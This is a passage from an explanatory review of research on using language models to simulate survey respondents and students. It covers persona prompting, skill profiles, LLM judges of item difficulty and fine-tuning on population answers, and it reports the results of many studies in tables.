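| Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 53% | 30% | 1% |

To fill a response matrix, the researcher must turn the probabilities into one answer. Rounding the average (3.15) gives "sometimes", and so does taking the most probable option. A random draw gives "sometimes" about half the time and "often" 30% of the time. If the probabilities were exactly right, always choosing "sometimes" would miss the real answer by 0.49 of a step on average, and a random draw would miss by 0.74. Random draws are less accurate for the individual, but only they would reproduce the spread of answers among many people with this profile.

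Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried all three methods. The table shows the similarity to the human data (1 is a perfect match) for four of the models and for a regression fitted to the profiles and answers of 163 other employees.

| | Answer shares: rounded | Answer shares: most probable | Answer shares: drawn | Item correlations: rounded | Item correlations: most probable | Item correlations: drawn |
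|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Clef | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Decider v1.1 27B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Regression | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Random draws improved the answer shares of all 14 models but weakened the correlations between items in every one, by more than half in seven cases. The draws for different items are independent once the profile is fixed, so the only correlations left are those the profile creates. A researcher who chooses the method after seeing the scores can therefore decide which property looks good, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė advise choosing the method beforehand.

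They also tested the probabilities as forecasts of the 100 employees' actual answers. The benchmark ignored the profiles and gave everyone the answer shares of the other 163 employees. On a score that penalises probability placed far from the real answer, all 14 models did 6% to 55% worse than the benchmark. Their rounded answers did 48% to 105% worse, so they predicted individuals less well than giving every option the same probability, which did 42% worse.

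Most of the models' loss came from being wrong about the employees as a whole. But even the regression, which had learned from real answers, beat the benchmark by only 1.0% (0.1 to 1.8), because the eleven facts in a profile are weak predictors of how someone will answer. The human data contain only one set of answers per employee, so they can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from stable differences that the profile leaves out and how much comes from each person's own uncertainty.

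Ordinary chatbots were far too confident. When 31 of them answered 20 times for each of up to 30 employees, their repeated answers typically varied about as much as an even choice between 1.4 options, compared with 3.9 for the real answer shares. Each model's pooled answers for all the employees predicted a given employee better than its answers for that employee did.

### Choosing the aim for the use

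A pollster who wants to know what share of the public supports a policy needs to match the population, and may not need simulated respondents. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compares panels of simulated people with asking the same model directly how the population answers. Asking directly gave an error score of 6.27, against 12.39 for the panels, and did better in all nine matched comparisons. Accurate totals are therefore not evidence that a model has simulated individual people.

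A publisher trying out an exam or a psychologist drafting a questionnaire needs varied rows of simulated answers that combine the way people's answers do, but no row has to match a particular pupil or patient. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) proposes a suitable test, which measures how well the simulated rows cover the range of real ones and compares that with how well a second sample of people covers it.

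Matching individuals is the right aim when someone will use the prediction for one person, for example to choose a pupil's next exercise or fill in an answer that a survey respondent skipped. The most probable answer is then the best single guess, but the probability of each answer is more informative. If totals are also needed, it is better to add up the probabilities than to count the guesses, because counting would turn the 70% share in the opening example into 100%.

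## Making a varied population by prompting

With persona prompting, simulated pupils differ only as far as their descriptions do, apart from chance. Here are five ways to describe a pupil who can subtract simple fractions but can't borrow from a whole number:

| The prompt contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Demographics | An 11-year-old girl who is entitled to free school meals |
| A number for ability | A student with an ability of −0.5 |
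| A label | A below-average student |
| A described level | A student at the Basic level, with a definition of what such students can do |
| A list of skills | A student who has mastered subtracting fractions but has not mastered borrowing |

From the list of skills, anyone can predict that this pupil will get 3/4 − 3/8 right and 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 wrong, because 4/12 is smaller than 7/12 and the pupil would have to borrow. The other descriptions don't support that prediction. Demographics are only loosely related to mathematics, which may be why the difficulty correlation for He-Yueya and colleagues' personas was at most 0.58 on the Eedi questions. Numbers and levels do concern mathematics, but they place every pupil on a single scale, so a pupil who can't borrow and one who can't find a common denominator get the same description if their scores are equal.

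### Numbers and labels

Ability numbers are specific to one test, so a model is unlikely to learn from ordinary text what a student with an ability of −0.5 knows. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers put ability numbers in the prompt. For a model without special training, the agreement between the requested ability and the ability shown in its answers was only 0.02 to 0.04.

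Labels have had mixed results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 played students at five levels. Its accuracy generally rose with the level on all three datasets, but the prompt did not transfer to other models, each of which needed its own. The bare labels that Li and colleagues used hardly changed how many questions their models got right.

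If labels produced real differences in ability, the simulated students' answers would also show which questions separate strong students from weak ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested this on 793 Cambridge English reading questions. They ran 42 models with four prompts each (no role, or a low, medium or high level of English), which gave 168 rows of answers. For each question, they correlated success on it with the score on the other questions from the same exam level, across the rows. They compared these correlations with the discrimination values from real candidates.

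Within exam levels, the rank correlation was 0.23, and it came mainly from differences between the 42 models rather than from the labels. Asking the models to estimate each question's discrimination directly gave lower correlations, with a median of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.17 across 168 attempts.

### Classes at four levels

Prompts work better when they describe each level more fully. NAEP, the American national assessment, sorts pupils into four levels (Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced) and defines what pupils at each level can do. *Take Out Your Calculators* used these definitions to simulate classes answering 631 NAEP mathematics items from grades 4, 8 and 12. Each prompt gave the pupil's grade and level, the definition of that level and the topic of the item, and told the model to "completely forget that you are an AI model".

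Each class was 25% Below Basic, 35% Basic, 25% Proficient and 15% Advanced, roughly the pattern in NAEP's own results. If 30%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the pupils at these levels answer an item correctly, the class's pass rate is

0.25 × 30% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.15 × 95% = 59%

The researchers used ten open models to simulate classes of 300 pupils and correlated the simulated pass rates with the national ones. The table also shows how many of the items each model answered correctly when not playing a pupil.

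| | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
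| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Averaging the pass rates from three of the Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. The researchers picked these three for their good results, which makes the average look slightly better than it should. Averaging all ten models gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74.

According to the paper, Gemma leads because models that do worse on the questions are better at imitating pupils who struggle. The table supports this only in comparisons between model families. Within the Gemma family, the weakest model at mathematics has the lowest average correlation and the strongest has the highest. The larger Llama model also beats the smaller one at every grade, and the three Qwen models are about equal. Gemma's advantage may therefore come from something else about how Google trained it, such as a greater readiness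 to play a role.

Samples of the models' reasoning support this. In one item, pupils must choose the expression that does not equal 2 × 5 × 8. Llama 3.1 8B, answering as a Below Basic pupil, calculated the product as 40 instead of 80 but still chose the correct option, so the response matrix doesn't show the mistake. Gemma 2 9B, in the same role, multiplied 20 by 3 to get 50 in a question about saving for a flute, and chose a wrong option.

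### Names and class size

The researchers also gave the simulated pupils names or ID codes. They tried this with Gemma 2 9B and classes of 50:

| | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Same name for the whole class | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Random ID codes | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Different names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The names came from a list of 24 women's and 24 men's names that Americans associate with four racial or ethnic groups. Classes with names from all four groups did better than classes with names from only one.

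Codes such as STU000142 helped even though they contain no information about a pupil, whereas a shared name did not help. A plausible reason is that any change to the prompt varies the model's answers, so the 50 pupils are no longer near-copies of four. Names helped more than codes, but the paper does not establish whether they made the prompts more specific or brought in stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. In classes where everyone had the same name, the grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 for Eun to 0.77 for Inaaya. Both are on the list of Asian women's names, so a stereotype about the group can't explain that difference.

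Larger classes also helped, but less. Going from 50 pupils to 300 raised the three correlations to 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74, which is no better than a class of 50 with different names. A class of 300 needs 189,300 answers for the 631 items, which takes four to five hours on one graphics processor for a model of this size.

### Simulation against a direct estimate

*Take Out Your Calculators* also asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would answer each item correctly. The correlations between their estimates and the real percentages were all between −0.14 and 0.15, including GPT-4o's. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not memorised NAEP's published results, because a model that had memorised them would have given good estimates.

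The result is weak evidence, though, that models can't judge difficulty. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings of SAT mathematics questions correlated at 0.55 with the real difficulties. Their prompt included the correct answer and the NAEP prompt did not, which may explain part of the gap. A better NAEP prompt might have narrowed simulation's lead considerably.

The method also did much worse outside NAEP. On 150 Eedi questions, a class of 300 from Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of 0.31, barely above the 0.28 reached by a text model trained on other Eedi questions. NAEP's definitions and proportions describe American pupils, so they may not suit British children who use a mathematics website.

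### A skill profile for each pupil

Zhou and colleagues replaced the four levels with lists of skills. Their method, Cognitive Diagnostic Profiling, has six steps:

1. List the skills that the test requires. The test of 15 fraction subtractions has five: subtracting fractions, simplifying them, separating a whole number from a fraction, borrowing from a whole number, and converting a whole number to a fraction.
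2. Form every combination of mastered and unmastered skills. Five skills give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 patterns.
3. Put each pattern into words. A fixed paragraph describes what a pupil with or without each skill can do.
4. Decide how many pupils get each pattern.
5. Collect the answers. The prompt asks the model, as an experienced teacher, to predict exactly what this pupil would write for all 15 items.
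6. Analyse the response matrix with the usual methods of test theory.

Zhou and colleagues carried out the fourth step in two ways. Even sampling makes every pattern equally likely, so about 31% of pupils have two skills, 31% have three, and only 3% have all five. The other method uses real prevalences, which a statistical model estimated from the answers of the 536 American pupils who took the test. By that estimate, 33% of pupils had all five skills and 19% had only one.

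They compared both classes with a third, generated with a prompt that asked only for a typical student's answers. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasons before it answers. Each cell gives the results for no profile, even sampling and real prevalences, in that order.

| | Overlap of abilities | Rank correlation of difficulties | Error in difficulties (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.52, 0.77, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.83, 0.89 | 3.96, 1.40, 0.73 |
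| Gemini 3.0 Flash, thinking | 0.36, 0.81, 0.83 | 0.24, 0.86, 0.90 | 6.31, 1.30, 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.35, 0.67, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.54, 0.68 | 6.57, 1.74, 2.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.32, 0.84, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.70, 0.75 | 5.95, 1.07, 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53, 0.56, 0.78 | 0.37, 0.40, 0.45 | 3.80, 2.70, 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.40, 0.51, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.51 | 4.20, 3.65, 2.99 |
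| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.45, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.54, 0.42, 0.48 | 4.50, 4.56, 3.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.40, 0.74, 0.73 | 4.46, 3.38, 3.50 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash with thinking improved the most. With even sampling, its rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86 and its error fell from 6.31 to 1.30. With real prevalences, the correlation reached 0.90 and the error fell to 0.90. The original error of 6.31 is so large partly because nearly every simulated pupil passed, which makes Rasch difficulties extreme. Measured in pass rates, the error still fell a lot, from 47 percentage points to 20 with even sampling and 10 with real prevalences. A hundred simulated pupils cost about $4 with this model and $14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

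### Where the profiles failed

In all eight set-ups, the simulated scores varied with the profiles. Across the 32 patterns, the correlation between these scores and those expected of real pupils with the same skills was at least 0.92. But many of the scores were at the wrong level. Mistral's simulated pupils got 4.2 fewer of the 15 items right than expected. With Qwen 3.5 27B, even simulated pupils who had mastered every skill only matched the real class's average score.

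DeepSeek with thinking made the opposite mistake, and its pupils scored 2.8 items too high. Sampling each kind of pupil equally often hid this, because it produced a class with fewer skills than the real one, and the two errors largely cancelled out. When each kind was sampled at its real prevalence, a third of the class had every skill and the excess became visible. The overlap of abilities fell from 0.84 to 0.71, and the error in the difficulties rose from 1.07 to 1.67. Using the real prevalences made the simulation worse because the model had misjudged what each kind of pupil could do.

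The three set-ups with thinking had the smallest errors under even sampling. Zhou and colleagues never ran Qwen or Mistral with thinking, so these failures may come from answering 15 fraction problems without any working rather than from the models.

The simulated classes were also less varied than the real one. The 536 real pupils produced 267 different rows of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.0 Flash with thinking produced 3 without profiles, 52 with even sampling and 33 with real prevalences. Even sampling therefore gave fewer than two rows for each of the 32 skill patterns, so simulated pupils with the same skills mostly got the same items right, although the prompt included a reminder that such pupils vary. Real pupils make slips and lucky guesses, and they differ in skills that aren't on the list.

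### How far to trust the fractions result

The real prevalences came from the answers of the same 536 pupils whose item difficulties the simulation was meant to predict. A publisher with a new test would have to estimate the prevalences from an earlier year group or ask teachers to estimate them. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat these results as an upper limit on what knowledge of the population can add. The results with even sampling do not have this problem.

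There are also only 15 items, so a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, and the further rise to 0.90 could easily be chance. The models may have seen the items in training, since researchers have analysed them for decades and they come with a free statistics package. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the same models did badly without profiles, but only a test on unpublished items could rule it out.

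It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. Experts have already worked out which skills each item needs. Suppose that a pupil gets an item right only if they have all of its skills. With even sampling, the pass rate would be 50% for items that need one skill, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. This rule ranks the items without any language model. Zhou and colleagues compared their profiles only with a prompt that had none, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the models improve on the rule.

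Fraction subtraction suits the method unusually well because each problem consists of a few steps that a pupil either can or can't do. It would be much harder to list such steps for a reading test, or for a medical exam on which candidates fail because they have forgotten a fact.

### Types of pupil found in real answers

A publisher that has answers to older questions can find the profiles in that data instead of asking experts for them. Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, did this with answers from 4,918 Eedi pupils. They used a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort the pupils into five groups according to which questions they got right. They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the questions on which each group did unusually well or badly, and it wrote a description of that type of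 pupil. The "Conceptual Reasoner", for example, understands why dividing by a fraction can make a number bigger but can't calculate 2/9 ÷ 3/4.

For each question, another model estimated how likely each type of pupil was to choose each option. A regression then predicted the question's difficulty from these estimates and the question's topic. On questions not used to fit the regression, the predictions explained 69% of the variation in difficulty, compared with 53% for the best earlier method.

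The comparison is loose because the earlier method used 327 questions without diagrams and this one used 900, with separately estimated difficulties. Krishnan and Savelka also didn't test a version without the five types, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from them. Unlike the simulated classes, the regression needs to be trained on hundreds of questions with known difficulties.

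### Reasons for answering differently

People with the same personality trait can still answer a questionnaire item differently. An extravert with plenty of friends may disagree with "I like attending social events". If many extraverts have such reasons to disagree, the item is a poor measure of extraversion. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) include these reasons, which they call mediators, in their personas.

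The prompt for each of their 500 simulated respondents began with a statement such as "I highly value conscientiousness" and a definition of the trait, followed by a few random personal details, including one mediator. One conscientious respondent, for example, took ballet lessons as a child and was learning to accept spontaneous opportunities that disrupt a routine. GPT-4.1 wrote the mediators, and a smaller model answered as the respondents.

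The respondents answered new items and an established questionnaire for the same trait. Lim and colleagues kept the new items whose answers correlated best with the questionnaire score, then checked the choice against answers from 307 people. The table shows how the chosen set ranks among all the sets they could have chosen, based on the human answers. A score of 100 means the chosen set was the best possible.

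| Basis for choosing items | Big Five personality traits | Schwartz's basic values | VIA character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 48 | 61 | 48 |
| Personas with real demographics | 31 | 76 | 63 |
| Personas without mediators | 82 | 86 | 48 |
| A model's ratings of the items | 80 | 87 | 76 |
| Personas with freely written mediators | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Personas with mediators from a psychological theory | 71 | 87 | 75 |

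Freely written mediators gave the best results on two questionnaires but did worse than using no mediators on the third. Neither kind of mediator beat the simpler methods on every questionnaire, and a developer would not know in advance which kind to use. Demographics were again a weak basis for personas, and on the Big Five they did worse than a random order.

These 500 respondents all have a high level of the trait, so they do not resemble a real population. Lim and colleagues also tried a mixture of high and low levels, which led to slightly worse items on two of the three questionnaires. They want to find items that still measure the trait when people have reasons to give answers that don't reflect it. A group of respondents that is good for this purpose could be useless for estimating how many people agree with each statement.

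### Judges against examinees

A model's ratings came close to the best simulation on one of those three questionnaires. On medical exams, ratings and comparisons by models did at least as well as the models' own answers. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* used models in both roles, with simple features such as the length of the question as a starting point. A regression learned to predict difficulty from some of the questions, and the table gives its rank correlations on the rest:

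| Information used | Medical licensing exam | Physician assistants' exam |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features only | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Features and examinees | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Features and a judge's comparisons | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Features, examinees and comparisons | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The judge, Gemma 4, repeatedly picked the harder of two questions. The examinees were other models that took the exam, and the data from them included their confidence in each answer. Adding this data to the judge's picks raised the correlations by 0.02 and 0.03, but both gains could be due to chance. A single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the full combination.

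Judges also need less computation. Most reached about 95% of their final accuracy after 10 to 15 comparisons per question, while a simulated class of 300 needs 300 answers per question. More comparisons didn't make a poor judge accurate. On the physician assistants' exam, Gemma 3's correlation stayed at about 0.06 regardless of the number of comparisons.

The 13 models in this comparison answered without personas, so the study does not show how a judge would compare with a class of skill profiles, the most promising kind of examinee. *Take Out Your Calculators* compared personas with direct estimates, but it used older models and a way of asking that produced almost no information. A fair comparison would have the same current model judge a set of unpublished questions and also answer them as the skill profiles.

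Until someone runs it, a publisher that only wants to sort new questions from easy to hard has good reason to start with a judge. Skill profiles are more useful for finding why an item is hard. If simulated pupils who can't borrow all fail an item meant to test simplifying, the publisher can change its numbers before any child sees it.

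## Training on a population's answers

Language models prompted to simulate pupils often stop making mistakes that they should keep making. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that they drop a misconception at any sign of correction and work out the answer afresh. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) reports that strong open models asked to continue a pupil's faulty reasoning often corrected the error, while a smaller model trained for the task followed the faulty steps better. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), small trained models generally predicted a student's next turn better than prompted models did, even when the prompt included a "cheat sheet".

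Training does not guarantee a realistic population either. When He-Yueya and colleagues trained models on people's answers in 2024, the result beat prompting only on the vocabulary of small children. Later researchers have tried more specific training targets, and each one preserves a different part of the variation in people's answers:

| The model learns to produce | What this should preserve | What was new in the tests |
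|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit a pupil's ability | How success depends on the pupil and the item | Items |
| Each group's answer shares | Shares on each question and differences between groups | Questions, countries or both |
| Answers that fit a person's trait scores | Which answers go together | Items and whole questionnaires |
| Answers that add up to a study's published results | Averages, spread and the effects of experiments | Studies |

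### Answers that fit a pupil's ability

In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) set out to predict the difficulty of new questions that students answer in their own words. They used two datasets. Smarter Balanced, which runs school tests in the United States, supplied about 85,000 answers to 49 reading questions for sixth graders, with each answer marked 0, 1 or 2. CodeWorkout contains 246 university students' first attempts at 50 Java exercises, with each attempt marked by the share of test cases it passed.

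Training had two stages. The researchers first estimated each pupil's ability with an IRT model that allows for partial marks. They then put the question and the numerical ability estimate in the prompt and fine-tuned small Llama models to produce the pupil's actual answer. After this fine-tuning, the ability given in the prompt had too little effect on the models' answers. For the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, the correlation between the requested ability and the mark of the answer was 0.52 on the reading questions and 0.22 on the Java exercises.

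The second stage used Direct Preference Optimization, the shortcut for training on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison sets a pupil's real answer against another pupil's answer to the same question. The real answer counts as preferred if

P(mark of the real answer) − P(mark of the other answer) > 0.1

where the IRT model supplies both probabilities for the ability of the pupil who wrote the real answer. For each real answer, the researchers picked up to three others at random from those that met the condition.

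Suppose the IRT model gives two pupils these chances on one question:

| | Mark 0 | Mark 1 | Mark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pupil | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Stronger pupil | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the weaker pupil wrote an answer worth 0, training ranks it above answers worth 1 or 2, because the differences are 0.15 and 0.35. If the stronger pupil wrote an answer worth 2, training ranks it above answers worth 0 or 1, including the same poor answer that ranked higher for the weaker pupil.

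Here the preferred answer depends on which pupil is answering, so a preference method can increase the variation among pupils. A pooled preference would have pushed every simulated pupil towards the best answer, as it pushed the model in the town's survey towards the library.

This stage probably reduces the variation within each pupil, though. If the weaker pupil wrote an answer worth 2, no other answer meets the condition, so that unexpectedly good answer isn't used in this stage. Every remaining comparison for this pupil favours a lower mark over a higher one, so training pushes the chance of a 0 above the 50% that the IRT model gives. The Java results fit this. Ability alone correlated with the simulated students' marks at 0.56, while the IRT model's predictions correlated with real students' marks at only 0.49, even though they also take the difficulty of the exercise into account.

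To estimate difficulties, Scarlatos and colleagues sampled 1,000 ability values to match the distribution among the real pupils and had the model answer each new item once for each value. A second trained model marked the answers, and an IRT model estimated difficulties from the marks. They repeated the experiment five times, holding out different items each time. Every test used items that were new to the model but the same population it had been trained on.

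| | Difficulty correlation, reading | Difficulty correlation, Java | Ability and mark, reading | Ability and mark, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar training items | 0.60 | 0.19 | | |
| Prompt with an ability label | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| First stage only | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Both stages | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The last three rows are for the 3-billion-parameter model. The method in the first row predicts an item's difficulty from the training items with the most similar text, so it needs no simulated pupils. On reading, this simple method does nearly as well as the first stage of training. It fails on Java, where exercises with similar wording can differ a lot in difficulty.

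The second stage made the simulated pupils follow their stated ability much more closely, but it did not clearly improve the difficulty estimates. The correlation rose for reading and fell for Java, while the rank correlation fell slightly for reading (from 0.58 to 0.57) and rose for Java (from 0.36 to 0.42). With the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, the second stage improved all six measures of difficulty. There are too few items to tell whether the second stage improves the estimates in general. If we treat the 49 reading questions as a random sample, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.80.

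The researchers also rescaled the predicted difficulties to match the average and spread of the training items, so these results do not show whether the simulated pupils were too strong or too weak overall. They were too weak on questions that asked for the main idea of a passage. Even simulated pupils of high ability tended to list facts from the passage, which made these questions look harder than they are. Small models may be more prone to this error, which is the reverse of the curse of knowledge.

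### Shares, and the differences between groups

A survey of 4,000 people may include only a dozen rural pensioners, too few to show reliably what rural pensioners think. A model that learns to reproduce the share of people in the sample who gave each answer also learns this noise. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore compared trained models with the sample itself, a baseline that earlier work had often left out. If a model's answers are no closer to the whole population's than the sample's are, a pollster might as well use the sample.

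The method first trains the model to predict the share of each group that gave each answer, where a group is everyone in the sample with the same background, such as age, sex and region. It then trains the model on the differences between groups. Suppose that, in most pairs of otherwise similar groups, people in towns rate the government about one point higher than people in the countryside, but the sample has only a dozen rural pensioners, who by chance rated it higher than urban pensioners did. The second stage takes the model's prediction for the larger group, urban pensioners, lowers it by the usual point, and trains the model to predict the result for rural pensioners. This training corrects only the prediction for the smaller group. The shift can differ between the top and the bottom of the scale.

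The researchers tested this on 20 questions from each of five large surveys from Europe, China and the rest of the world. They trained the model on a random sample of 1,000 to 4,000 people and compared its answers with the full survey. The test used the same questions as the training, so only the other respondents were new. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.81 with prompting alone, 0.121 after training on shares, and 0.106 after both stages. The sample's own distance from the full survey was 0.135.

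Training on shares alone came closer to the truth than the sample did in only 48% to 63% of groups, depending on the survey. Adding the second stage raised this to 94% to 99%. Huang and colleagues estimate that a pollster could then reach the same accuracy with 53% to 69% fewer respondents. Their average distances suggest a smaller reduction, of about 38%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so lowering the average distance from 0.135 to 0.106 is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many respondents. With very large samples, the advantage nearly disappears.

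The method assumes that the gap between town and country is about the same for everyone. If pensioners were an exception, the second stage would smooth away a true difference. Ordinary regression methods can also use information from large groups to correct estimates for small ones, but the main comparisons do not include any. It is therefore unclear how much the language model contributes when a pollster already has answers to the question.

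A language model has a clearer advantage on questions that nobody in the target group has answered. In a second experiment, the models learned from one set of questions in the World Values Survey and 46 countries. The researchers then tested them on new questions, on eight African countries, and on both at once. These are the Wasserstein distances for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | New questions | New countries | Both new |
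|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.088 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Trained on shares | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Trained on shares and differences | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on shares, and this part carries over to new countries. The second stage reduces the distance by a further 18% on new questions, but by only 7% in new countries and 5% when both the question and the country are new. The researchers attribute the smaller reductions in new countries to differences between groups that come from the training population and may not hold elsewhere.

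Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how well training on shares carries over to new questions. Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA, using the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's shares equal the population's. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately did slightly better than training (0.11), but this requires the answers that the model is supposed to predict.

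Jo then used a larger set of Pew questions to train the model on one topic at a time and test it on the others. Nearly every combination of topics improved the match. The gains were largest between related topics, such as when the model was trained on politics or COVID-19 and tested on trust in institutions. A pollster could therefore expect old surveys on other subjects to help somewhat, and those on related subjects to help more.

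Open-ended questions were much harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something other than books that people read, training reduced the total variation only from 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of the new questions, the trained model still produced no answer that matched any that people gave.

Training on shares treats each question separately, so it does little to restore the correlations between one respondent's answers.

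### Answers from five trait scores

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, used personality trait scores as the input. They started with 15,775 people's answers to a 50-item questionnaire. A factor model turned each person's answers into a score for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each score can be any number, not just "high" or "low".

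A small network converts the scores into eight vectors, which go in front of the question as if they were words. Small additional matrices, called adapters, adjust the last 12 layers of the language model, and the rest of the model stays frozen. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trainable parts are 0.4% of its size. These parts were trained to predict each person's answers to 30 of the 50 items from that person's scores.

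The researchers made a population by randomly drawing sets of five scores with the same averages, variances and correlations as people's scores. The model gave a probability to each point on the answer scale, and the researchers drew the answer from these probabilities. Always taking the most probable answer would have removed variation that factor analysis needs, because a person's answers to two items about the same trait seldom agree perfectly.

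The table compares the simulated population with people on the 20 items left out of training and on the BFI-2, a different questionnaire of 60 items. The ranges cover the Qwen model and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Except for alpha, the figures for people come from comparing two random halves of the human sample.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Factor congruence, new items | 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
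| The same, neuroticism only | 0.98 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Factor congruence, new questionnaire | 0.98 | about 0.80 |
| Error in the correlations between traits, new items | 0.20 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Average alpha, new items | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.55 |

Training restored much of the grouping of items. When the Qwen model was given the same five scores in an ordinary prompt, congruence on the new items was only 0.46 to 0.50, so the gain comes from training rather than from the extra information about each person. The gain also required the language model's knowledge of what the items mean. A small network that received the scores and a numerical summary of each item's text reached only 0.40 on the new items and 0.28 on the new questionnaire.

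The simulated population reproduced the strength of correlations less accurately. Traits that go together among people mostly went together in the simulation, partly because the scores were drawn that way, but the error in the size of these correlations was more than three times what two groups of people would show. Alpha was too low, so a developer who trusted these simulated respondents would underestimate a questionnaire's reliability. The prompted employees in the Lithuanian audit had mostly been too consistent, which would lead a developer to overestimate it.

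Congruence can't detect this weakness because it compares the pattern of the loadings, and halving every loading would leave it unchanged. This may also be why congruence typically varied by only 0.02 to 0.05 between sampling temperatures of 0.4 and 1.2. The temperature did affect the spread of answers, which matched people's best at around 1.1 to 1.2, or possibly higher.

The result on the 20 new items makes the trained model look slightly better than it is, for two reasons. The factor model used answers to all 50 items, including these 20, to calculate the scores, and the researchers used the 20 items to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Neither reason applies to the BFI-2, whose human answers came from 1,733 other people who took it in Czech.

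A stricter test is whether the simulated population shows relationships that nobody put into it. Milano and Marocco gave it questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and compared their correlations with the Big Five to published correlations. The average agreement was 0.87, only slightly above the 0.82 obtained by simply assuming that desirable traits go together and that neuroticism is the one undesirable trait.

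They therefore used a regression to separate the traits. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained models, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership, as the literature says. For self-esteem and procrastination, the expected trait came first in only five and six of the ten. For grit they could also compare the model with 4,029 people who had answered the same items:

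| Correlation with grit | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Openness | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | −0.32 | −0.33 |

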